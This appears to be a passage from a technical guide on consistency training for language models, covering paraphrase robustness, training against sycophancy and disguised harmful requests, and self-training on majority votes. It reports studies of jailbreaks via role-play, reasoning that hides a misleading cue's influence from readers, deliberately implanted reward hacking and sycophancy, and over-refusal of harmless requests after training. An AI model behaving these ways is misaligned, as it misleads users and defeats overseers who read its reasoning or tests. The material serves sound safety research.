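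The task loss penalizes collapse. If half the labelled questions have the answer "yes", the best constant prediction is 50%, which gives a task loss of ln 2 = 0.693. If every question looked like the pair above, the total loss without collapse would be 0.105 + 0.226λ, so collapse would lower it only if λ exceeded 2.6. This limit differs between models, but too large a weight does harm in practice. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, found that Qwen3-0.6B performed about equally well with weights from 0.1 to 10, while a weight of 100 lowered its average score by about 30%.

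Three other guards help:

- **A fixed target.** Training treats the prediction for the original wording as a constant and adjusts only the prediction for the rewording. Otherwise it could also close the gap by making the better prediction worse.
- **Filtering.** Training skips examples with a doubtful target. Xie and colleagues required a confidence above 80% on CIFAR-10, and Sohn and colleagues required 95%. Few predictions pass early on, so training starts with the easy examples.
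- **Early stopping.** You save the model at intervals and keep the version that does best on labelled questions held back from training.

A model that confidently gives every input the same label matches its fixed target and passes every filter, so you need at least some labelled questions, if only to choose when to stop training.

### Four designs

The simplest design is to fine-tune the model on several wordings of each labelled question, all paired with the same right answer. The loss has no consistency term, but the model becomes more consistent because every wording trains it towards the same answer.

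Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), which Qiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model on the right answer under two wordings of the same input. It also adds a consistency loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output distributions for the two wordings.

CoIN, which Yan and colleagues proposed in the same year, makes the model's internal activations more similar for two wordings of the same question and less similar for questions that share an instruction but differ in content. Making the activations for different questions less similar also helps prevent collapse.

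*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model towards the answer it gives to most wordings of a question. The model answers each unlabelled question in 4 to 15 wordings. If it gives the same answer to more than half of them, that answer becomes the pseudo-label for all of them. Otherwise, training skips the question. A second loss term takes the wordings where the model is most confident in the majority answer, averages its predictions for them, and pulls its predictions for the other wordings towards that average.

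Swarm distillation instead pulls the model's prediction for each wording towards the average across all wordings. In the earlier example, three wordings gave "yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. The average is 0.40, so swarm distillation would train all three to favour "no", while the pseudo-label would be "yes".

The table shows how each method changed Qwen2.5-3B's results, averaged over 11 data sets. *Pairwise agreement* is the chance that two wordings picked at random get the same answer. If eight of ten wordings get one answer and the other two get another, pairwise agreement is 64%, although 80% of the answers match the most common one. The last column is the standard deviation of F1 across wordings. All figures are in percentage points.

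| Training | Average F1 | Pairwise agreement | Variation across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | +1.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Majority pseudo-labels only | +8.4 | +11.7 | −3.1 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | +8.9 | +11.6 | −3.3 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the majority pseudo-labels, and the second term adds about half a point of F1. The full method had similar effects on Llama-3.2-3B.

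The gain from training depends partly on how often the majority answer is right. On StoryCloze, where the model picks the ending of a story, the majority answers had an F1 of 89%, and training raised the model's average F1 from 85% to 96%. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the majority answers had an F1 of only 1%. Training raised pairwise agreement from 85% to 87% but lowered F1 from 11.5% to 10.0%. On HellaSwag, the model's F1 rose from 35% to 70% although the majority answers had an F1 of only 38%, so their quality can't explain the gain.

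The method still uses some labels. Hejabi and colleagues used up to 1,000 labelled questions per data set to decide which saved version of the model to keep, and they chose the settings separately for each data set. For StoryCloze, they used 1,000 labelled questions to choose the version and only 871 unlabelled ones for training. They didn't test whether training directly on those labels would have worked better.

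On RTE, training moved the model's activations closer together for questions with the same right answer and further apart for questions with different answers, so it didn't simply collapse all questions into similar activations.

### Which strategy works best?

Sadrieh and Štefánik compared the first three designs under the same conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B on 48 data sets, then tested them on 11 data sets with kinds of task that were not in the training data, such as judging whether one text follows from another. The tests therefore combined new tasks with new wordings. The rewordings changed the phrasing, the structure of the prompt and the order of the options.

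They tried three ways of arranging the wordings in training, which updates the model once per batch of 256 examples. They shuffled all wordings at random, put all wordings of a question into the same batch, or used only one wording pattern per batch. As a baseline, they trained on a single wording for each data set.

Their main measure was ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that the output shares with the reference answer. The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged over the four models. It uses the best and worst wordings for each data set.

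| Training | Average wording | Best | Worst | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording per data set | 56.7 | 68.3 | 36.3 | 32.0 |
| All wordings, shuffled | 59.9 | 68.7 | 41.5 | 27.2 |
| All wordings of a question in one batch | 59.6 | 68.0 | 44.1 | 23.9 |
| One wording pattern per batch | 59.9 | 69.1 | 44.2 | 24.9 |
| PPCL | 59.0 | 68.4 | 40.9 | 27.5 |
| CoIN | 58.9 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 25.3 |

Training on several wordings raised the average score by two to three points and the worst score by five to eight. Adding the extra losses from PPCL and CoIN did no better than training on many wordings alone. Seleznyov and colleagues similarly found that a penalty for answering differently in different formats made fine-tuning worse. All the methods left a large spread, equal to 40 to 47% of the average score, compared with 56% for the baseline.

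The small models gained most. With one wording pattern per batch, Llama-3.2-1B's worst score rose from 21.0 to 36.3. Training for longer on single wordings raised it only to 24.2, so the variety of wordings mattered more than the extra training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same strategy lowered the worst score from 51.9 to 49.3, while CoIN raised it to 53.0. Qwen3-8B averaged 66.0 with four worked examples in the prompt and no training, close to the 67.3 of the best trained version. The examples came from the test task, which favoured prompting.

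Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend using one wording pattern per batch or shuffling. When all wordings of a question share a batch, their effects partly cancel out, because they push 57 to 64% of the model's parameters in opposite directions. This probably matters less than the percentages suggest, since putting all the wordings in one batch gave almost the same average and worst scores as using one pattern per batch, and the smallest spread of all.

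The choice of measure matters more, because the gains nearly disappeared when the software gave the models a list of options and picked the most probable one. Using one pattern per batch changed average accuracy by −0.2 to +2.2 points, depending on the model, and all methods were within 0.3 points of each other on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, though, PPCL had the best accuracy, at 58.7% compared with 54.5% for the baseline. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer ROUGE-L because it tests what the model writes. But the smaller gains in accuracy suggest that much of the ROUGE-L improvement came from writing answers in the expected form, which a system that reads label probabilities doesn't need.

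The extra losses didn't help because the model learned to be consistent only on familiar tasks with familiar wordings. On new questions from the training tasks, PPCL reduced Llama-3.2-1B's divergence between wordings to 0.024, compared with 0.109 for the baseline. On the new tasks, its divergence was 0.088, higher than the baseline's 0.070.

CoIN strongly separated different questions in the model's activations, but only at the end of the correct answer, where training applied the loss. At the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, the effect was small or absent. A model in use isn't given the correct answer, so separation at that later point can't help it produce one.

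Flip-Flop Consistency transferred better in Hejabi and colleagues' own tests. When they trained on one data set and tested on another, average F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations. For each of four data sets, they also held back five wordings, and training on the others improved results on those five. Sadrieh and Štefánik didn't test this method, and the two studies differ in their models, measures and training data, so their results don't show that training towards the consensus is better than using many labelled wordings. If you have unlabelled questions from your task, it is worth comparing both methods on them.

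### Consistency as a general objective

Giving the same answer to rewordings is one case of a broader aim. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models on the relations between answers as well as on single answers. They define a function φ that scores several questions and answers together. It is 0 if the answers are related in the way the questions require, and −1 if they aren't. Training then maximises

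usual objective + λ × average φ

Consistency requires a model to give the same answer to paraphrases of a question, but some other pairs of questions require different answers. For example, a model that answers "yes" to "Is Lima south of Quito?" should answer "no" to "Is Quito south of Lima?" Training a model to ignore hints and pressure from users also counts as consistency training.

Computing φ only requires checking whether the answers fit together, so developers don't need to know the right ones. Pres and colleagues suggest that a language model can do this checking. Developers could use φ as a reward in reinforcement learning, or they could generate answers, keep only the consistent sets and fine-tune on those.

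The main objection is that consistent answers, like answers that agree, can be wrong. For example, a model that has north and south reversed answers both questions about Lima and Quito consistently but wrongly. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also avoid contradictions by giving vague, overcautious answers, or become too rigid where context should matter. They therefore recommend training for consistency alongside the usual objectives, or limiting how far the model can move from its earlier version. Their position paper includes no experiment to show how well this works.

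Training a model towards a consensus answer also makes its mistakes harder to notice. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under two of five wordings and gives the same wrong answer under the other three. A majority vote would pick the wrong answer, and successful training would make the model give it under all five wordings. This removes the disagreement that would have been a reason to send the question to a person.

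### Testing a trained model

A test that reuses the training wordings can miss all of these failures. A better one works as follows:

1. Sort the rewordings by kind, such as paraphrases, changes of layout, reordered options and typing errors. Keep at least one whole kind out of training, along with some wordings of every other kind and all the test questions.
2. For each test question, write a near-copy with a different right answer. If a shop accepts returns within 30 days, ask about an item bought 28 days ago and one bought 32 days ago.
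3. Run the original and trained models on the same questions, with several samples per wording. Report accuracy, agreement, and the best and worst wordings separately for training wordings, new wordings of a familiar kind, and the held-out kind.
4. Count the pairs from step 2 in which both answers are right. On 100 yes-or-no pairs, a model that always answers "yes" has 50% accuracy and perfect agreement, but gets no pair right. A model that is independently right on 80% of questions gets about 64 pairs right.
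5. Fine-tune a second copy on the same questions and wordings for the same number of steps, without the consistency term. If it does as well, leave the term out.
6. Compare the trained model's single call with a vote over several wordings by the original model, using question-by-question differences.

If accuracy improves on the training wordings but not on the held-out kind, the model has probably learned those particular wordings, and adding more kinds of rewording is a better next step than increasing λ. If agreement rises but the number of correct pairs falls, the model has started to ignore differences that matter. Lowering λ may help, but it is better to check first whether some of the training rewordings changed the right answer.

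## Training a model to ignore misleading cues in the prompt

A prompt can contain a *cue*, something that favours one answer without giving a good reason for it. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about oil spills. Without a cue, GPT-3.5 reasoned that spills typically reduce the nutrients available to plants, and chose A. When the prompt favoured B, as it would if the user wrote "I think it is B", the model argued that oil can break down and add nutrients, and chose B. Giving answers that match the user's views, even when those views are wrong, is called *sycophancy*. Drawing more samples from the same prompt does not remove sycophancy or other errors that the prompt causes.

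Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses in which a model had followed a misleading cue, and for most kinds of cue the reasoning never mentioned it. On MMLU, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to prompts with cues gave a coherent argument for the wrong answer that the cue favoured. A person who doesn't know the answer could easily accept such an argument.

### Copying the response to the clean prompt

*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues proposed, uses the model's own response to the question without the cue:

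1. Give the model the question without a cue (the *clean prompt*) and sample a response.
2. Add a cue that favours an option picked at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the response from step 1 to the prompt from step 2.
4. Mix in ordinary instructions, with responses from the same model, so that it still follows instructions well.

If y is the clean response, training minimises

loss = −ln p(y | prompt with cue)

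This needs no answer key. The random choice in step 2 means the cue sometimes favours the right option, so training doesn't simply teach the model to avoid whatever the user suggests.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such pairs and 10,000 ordinary instructions. The training cue was always a user's suggested answer, but they worded it in 64 slightly different ways and placed it at different points in the prompt. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on clean prompts paired with the model's own responses to them.

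The *biased reasoning rate* is how often the model picks a particular wrong option when a cue favours it, minus how often it picks that option without the cue. For the "Are you sure?" and order cues, it is how often the model changes its answer. The table gives the rates in per cent, for question sets that the training didn't use.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
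| User asks "Are you sure?" after a right answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square marks the answers | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Worked examples judge bets by their outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answer planted in the model's earlier turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two texts to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
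| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the average for the eight untrained cues by 37%. The control produced nearly a third of that reduction, so part of it comes from fine-tuning on the model's own responses rather than from the cues. When training used only one wording of the suggestion, the reduction on untrained cues was only 20%.

The method helped little when the prompt contained an argument for a wrong answer, perhaps because the model copies the flawed steps instead of just favouring an option. It reduced bias from the order of two texts no more than the control did. No prompt can leave out that cue, since the texts have to appear in some order. The method also didn't make answers more stable across ten paraphrases of a question, so a model that needs to resist misleading cues and answer paraphrases consistently has to be trained for both.

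Accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as the control's 61.1%. It fell further, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks where the instructions require the model to repeat a user's mistake. Some of the training evidently taught the model to ignore text it should have used.

### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind study from October 2025, compared BCT with a method that works on the model's internal activations. In a language model, each token has a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. *Activation consistency training* (ACT) trains the model so that these numbers are nearly the same with and without the cue:

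loss = average over layers l and positions t of ‖h(l, t, prompt with cue) − h₀(l, t, clean prompt)‖²

Here h is the residual stream of the model in training and h₀ is that of the original model, which stays fixed. If h were (1.5, 1.0) and h₀ were (1.0, 2.0) at one position, that position would contribute 0.5² + 1.0² = 1.25. ACT does not use responses. It averages only over the tokens that both versions of the prompt share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable.

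An initial experiment copied activations from a run on the prompt without the cue into a run on the prompt with it, to test whether matching activations could work. Gemma 2 2B normally avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time. Copying activations at one layer raised this to 65%, and copying them at every layer raised it to 86%.

The main experiments used four of Google's open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. For comparison, one other method fine-tuned the model on stored responses that GPT-3.5 had written for the earlier BCT study. Another, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trained the model to favour its clean response over its response to the prompt with the cue. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of MMLU questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions.

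| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | Stored responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 |
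| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 |

BCT and ACT worked about equally well on the Gemma models, each raising the first figure by roughly 10 to 15 points with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Misleading cues already had little effect on Gemini, which gained three points from BCT and less than one from ACT.

The two methods differed much more on harmful requests. Most models refuse a plainly worded harmful request but may comply when the user disguises it, for example as role-play. Here the plain request is the clean prompt and the disguise is the cue. Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model refused when plain and answered when disguised.

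| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests answered (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Disguised harmful requests answered (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

After BCT, the model answered almost none of the disguised requests on one test, but it also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests on another. Those harmless requests looked harmful, so the refusal rate for ordinary users would be much lower. The trade-off was better for Gemma 3 27B, where BCT cut the share of ClearHarm requests answered from 76.4% to 11.0%, and the model still answered 89.4% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 97.1%. Adding harmless examples to the training data would probably reduce the unnecessary refusals,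 but the study kept the methods separate and didn't test this.

Training with the BCT and ACT losses together did no better than BCT alone. The two losses also changed Gemma 3 4B differently. BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and ACT hardly lowered BCT's loss.

### Why the model should write its own targets

A stored set of good responses can go out of date if the developer changes its rules about what the model should say, or if the responses came from a weaker model than the one in training. BCT avoids both problems by sampling new targets from the current model.

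The second problem was severe in the sycophancy experiments. Training Gemini on GPT-3.5's stored responses lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training it on its own responses lowered accuracy to 89.1%.

For disguised requests, the stored responses came from the previous generation of Google's models, and the results were mixed. Gemini answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests after training on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 73.1% after BCT, but it also answered more of the harmful ones with the stored responses. All three models tested had lower MMLU accuracy with stored responses, by less than two points. Fresh targets therefore matter most when the stored responses come from a much weaker model. Stored responses from a recent model may be good enough if they still follow your rules.

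### What the later methods match

BCT samples its targets once, before training starts. During training, the model always continues from the earlier words of a clean response, but in use it continues from its own words, which the cue may already have influenced. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore train on the model's current responses to the prompt with the cue. A frozen copy of the original model gets the clean prompt and computes how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. For each token, the loss is

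ln p(token | prompt with cue, earlier tokens) − ln p₀(token | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

where p is the probability from the model in training and p₀ from the frozen copy. If the cue makes the token "B" 60% likely and the frozen copy gives it 15%, the difference is ln 4 = 1.39, and training makes that token less likely.

Across three models, on-policy training reduced the share of answers that matched a user's wrong suggestion from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT reduced it to 11.2%. BCT for sycophancy lowered GPT-OSS-20B's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about seven points of the original. On-policy training takes more computation than BCT because the model has to generate new responses throughout training.

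Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried two other internal targets. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and an *MLP*, which processes each token separately. The researchers trained the model to keep either the attention weights or the MLP's activations the same with and without the cue. Averaged over five models, matching attention left 1.9% of the original bias on held-out tests, and matching MLP activations left 19%. Both methods left less bias than BCT on these tests.

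Gemma models also sometimes write distressed-sounding responses after a user repeatedly rejects their work. BCT nearly eliminated this behaviour, but the internal-matching methods, ACT and the two new ones, increased it. The behaviour builds up over a series of responses, while these methods compare only the shared parts of the prompts.

*Rate matching*, which Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, introduced, doesn't compare texts or activations. It samples many responses to each version of the prompt and compares how often they choose the option that the cue favours. A response to the prompt with the cue then earns the reward

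−(p − p_clean) × (T − p)

where p is that rate with the cue, p_clean is the rate without it, and T is 1 if this response chose the option and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the rates are 40% and 5%. A response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Once the two rates match, every response gets zero.

The table compares the 2026 methods. The results come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods against one another.

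| Method | What training matches | Text it trains on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy (Han and colleagues) | Probability of each token | Current responses | 8.1% of answers matched a wrong suggestion, compared with 11.2% for BCT |
| Attention (Gautam and colleagues) | How much each token draws on earlier ones | Prompts with aligned tokens | 1.9% of the original bias left |
| MLP (Gautam and colleagues) | Activations inside each layer | Prompts with aligned tokens | 19% of the original bias left |
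| Rate matching (Imran and colleagues) | How often responses follow the cue | Current responses | Worked with 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 |

Rate matching, in the last row, used only 64 questions, but it sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, for a total of 16,384 responses.

Rate matching doesn't need a clean prompt, because training can also pull the rates for all versions of a prompt towards their average. The general approach is therefore useful for making a model even-handed on political topics, where neither side's prompt is neutral. For example, one prompt might ask for help arguing for a policy and another for help arguing against it, and training would reward responses of similar depth and tone.

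### Sometimes the user is right

All these methods assume that the cue is irrelevant, but a user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a question has two options, and the model on its own gives A a probability of 60%. The user suggests B, and users who make such suggestions are right 80% of the time, independently of the model. The probability that B is right is then

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%

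so the model should switch. BCT trains it to stay with A. In training, a random cue is right only as often as a guess, so ignoring it loses nothing. Real users may do much better than guessing, especially about their own work.

A test that includes only wrong suggestions can't detect this loss. For reward models, which score responses during another model's training, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports separately how often a wrong suggestion overturns a right judgement and how often a right suggestion corrects a wrong one. You can measure the same two rates before and after consistency training. If both fall, the model has become harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

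### When training hides the cue's influence

A clean response never mentions the cue, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one. BCT therefore penalises the model for writing "you suggested B, but the evidence favours A" as well as for choosing B. This penalty could teach the model to stop mentioning the cue while still following it, which would make its reasoning less useful for detecting the cue's influence.

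Imran and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained with one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested with that and five others. For questions where adding the cue had switched the answer to the option it favoured, they counted how often the response mentioned the cue. After BCT, mentions fell substantially for both models, but not for a control trained on clean prompts alone. After rate matching, mentions didn't fall significantly for any of the five untrained cues, though they did for the trained cue in GPT-OSS-20B.

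Chance switches may explain part of the fall. The models answered fewer than one in five of these very hard questions correctly, so an answer could easily switch by chance between two samples. If BCT removes most of the switches that the cue causes, more of the remaining ones are chance switches, and we wouldn't expect a response to mention a cue that didn't affect it. This can't easily explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, though, where BCT reduced mentions of the untrained cues without significantly reducing the average rate of switching. I think the evidence for hiding is good enough that anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning should prefer a method that doesn't constrain the reasoning, such as rate matching.

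The earlier results don't settle whether BCT makes a model less likely to mention a suggestion it follows. In Chua and colleagues' data, only 4% of the GPT-3.5 responses that followed the user's suggestion mentioned it before BCT, and none did afterwards, so the rate had little room to fall.

### When the clean response has the fault

BCT trains the model to repeat whatever it does without the cue, including its mistakes. GPT-3.5 was right on about 63% of the clean test questions. If that rate held for the training questions, more than a third of the training targets would have been wrong, and the model would have learned to keep those wrong answers when a user disagreed. For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts where the clean response was a refusal. Filtering factual questions in the same way requires an answer key, and one of the method's main attractions is that it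 otherwise doesn't need one.

A behavioural fault in the clean responses may be worse than scattered errors. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately trained faults into open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They made 108 flawed models, each with one of four faults:

- *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that only passes the known tests;
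- *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice;
- a false association between a topic in restaurant reviews and the rating;
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They then applied seven consistency methods. Five fine-tune the model on its own responses after selecting, filtering, revising or scoring them, and the other two are BCT and ACT. The first column of figures covers all seven methods. The other two columns each give the average change in the fault rate, in percentage points, over 20 runs.

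| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer | Change with BCT | Change with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| False association | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

BCT and ACT reduced reward hacking in 39 of 40 runs, but ACT increased sycophancy in most of its runs. BCT also increased sycophancy on average, though this could be due to chance, since sycophancy fell in 7 of its 20 runs.

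Africa and Mani propose that the result depends on how stable a fault is. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, so sampling and rewording did not remove the fault. Reward hacking took many forms, and training on the model's own responses tended to remove it. As evidence, they compared the training responses that a small and a large model generated for the same prompts. The two sets differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

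They also tested which part of the procedure was responsible. Fine-tuning on one greedy response per prompt, with no selection, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7). Selecting the response with the highest average log-probability raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its response raised it by 7.8. Selection and revision therefore seem to cause the rise in sycophancy for those methods. They attribute the reductions in other faults to a shift in the overall mix of training responses. That explanation is incomplete, because a single unselected response comes from the flawed model itself and should shift that mix very little.

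ACT uses no responses, so neither selection nor revision can explain the rise with that method. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan's results to the models' starting point. In their account, ordinary models are seldom sycophantic on clean prompts, so consistency training extends good behaviour to prompts with misleading cues. The flawed models' clean responses often contained the fault already, so training spread the fault. This explanation is plausible but needs a direct test. In their printed example, the clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor without giving the user's answer, so the model has nothing to agree with, though it might still reply in its usual approving style.

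Another comparison supports the explanation. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in flawed models made from Llama 3.1 base models, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in those made from the instruction-tuned versions. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where BCT reduced sycophancy, had also been instruction-tuned. The results are therefore compatible, and the usual order of training, in which a model learns to behave acceptably before consistency training, is safer.

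Training can change behavior you didn't mean to change, even from a sound starting point. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm after repeated rejection, the share of harmful requests it answered on one test rose from 49% to 87%, perhaps because training had taught it to keep engaging under pressure. Before training, it is worth reading a sample of the clean responses and dropping prompts where they show the fault. Tests after training should cover the cue you trained on, refusals, harmless requests, and both right and wrong suggestions.

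## Training a model on its own majority answers

A vote over 40 samples takes 40 calls for every question. If a model's majority answers are more accurate than its single answers, you can instead train it to give the majority answer in one call. This requires no labelled answers, but it also reinforces majority answers that are wrong.

### From distilling an ensemble to copying a vote

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained one network, the student, to reproduce the averaged probabilities of an ensemble. If p̄(y) is the ensemble's average probability for label y and q(y) is the student's, training minimises

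loss = −Σ p̄(y) ln q(y)

which is smallest when q equals p̄. Suppose three networks give "wolf" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and "dog" the rest. The student learns to give "wolf" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. Training on the winning label alone would lose the information that this wolf looks rather like a dog.

Training a language model on the average of its own repeated answers does nothing. Forty answers to one prompt are samples from the model's own distribution, so their average matches that distribution, apart from sampling error. To change the model, training has to use only the majority answer.

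### Three ways to train on the vote

The simplest way to train a model on its own majority answers is fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) sampled several chains of thought for each question, took the majority answer as the pseudo-label, and fine-tuned the model on the chains that reached it.

Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, also used the losing chains, by training the model to prefer a chain with a common answer to one with a rare answer. With direct preference optimisation, the loss for a majority chain w and a minority chain l is

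loss = −ln σ(τg), where g = ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))

Here π is the probability from the model being trained, π₀ is the probability from a fixed earlier copy, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start, g is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, g rises to ln 4 and, with τ = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

*Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced, trains the model on the very questions it has to answer:

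1. Sample 64 responses to a question and take the majority answer.
2. Keep 32 of the responses. Give each a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Subtract the average reward of the group and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Make responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.
5. Repeat with the updated model, which produces a new vote.

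If 8 of the 32 responses match the majority answer, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each matching response then scores +1.73, and each of the others scores −0.58. If all 32 match, every score is zero, so the question no longer contributes to training. A wrong answer that becomes unanimous is therefore hard to correct.

### What a round of training does to the answers

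In a simplified version of one training round, the language model answers a question twice, and the answer is kept only if the two match. An answer that makes up a share p of the model's samples is kept with probability p², so the new shares are the squares of the old ones, rescaled to add up to 1. The table shows how the shares change for two questions with three possible answers each.

| Question and answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
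|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question: correct answer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| First question: wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| First question: other wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Second question: correct answer | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Second question: leading wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Second question: other wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

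Training increases the share of whichever answer is most common. Each round squares the ratio between two answers' shares, so even a narrow lead soon becomes decisive. In this mathematical model, a single sample eventually becomes as accurate as the starting model's majority vote, but never more accurate.

### What TTRL gained

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each test, without the answers, and then measured the accuracy of a single sample on the same test. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training.

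| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7 → 73.0 | 7.7 → 15.8 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7 → 83.4 | 12.9 → 40.2 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.8 → 83.2 | 7.9 → 24.0 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 82.3 → 89.3 | 26.9 → 46.7 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 → 63.7 | 4.6 → 10.0 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 40.8 → 51.0 | 0.8 → 0.0 | – |

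The gains were large in mathematics and small on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy during training stayed close to that of a copy that Zuo and colleagues trained on the true answers.

Training takes far more computation than voting on the same questions. Ten passes over MATH-500 with 64 responses per question require 320,000 responses, ten times as many as a single 64-sample vote on every question. The extra computation makes sense only if the trained model will answer many more questions.

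The improvement carries over to other questions. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) applied TTRL to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B using only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.7% to 65.5%, a gain about four fifths as large as that from training on MATH-500 itself.

### Can training beat the starting vote?

Zuo and colleagues report that a single sample from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate than a vote over 64 samples from the original model on every benchmark they compared. This could not happen in the squaring model, which treats every question separately. A real network uses the same weights for all questions, so training on questions with correct majorities can improve its algebra, or teach it to finish before it runs out of tokens. Either change can make the correct answer the most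 common one on another question. TTRL votes again in every round, so it can then train on the corrected label.

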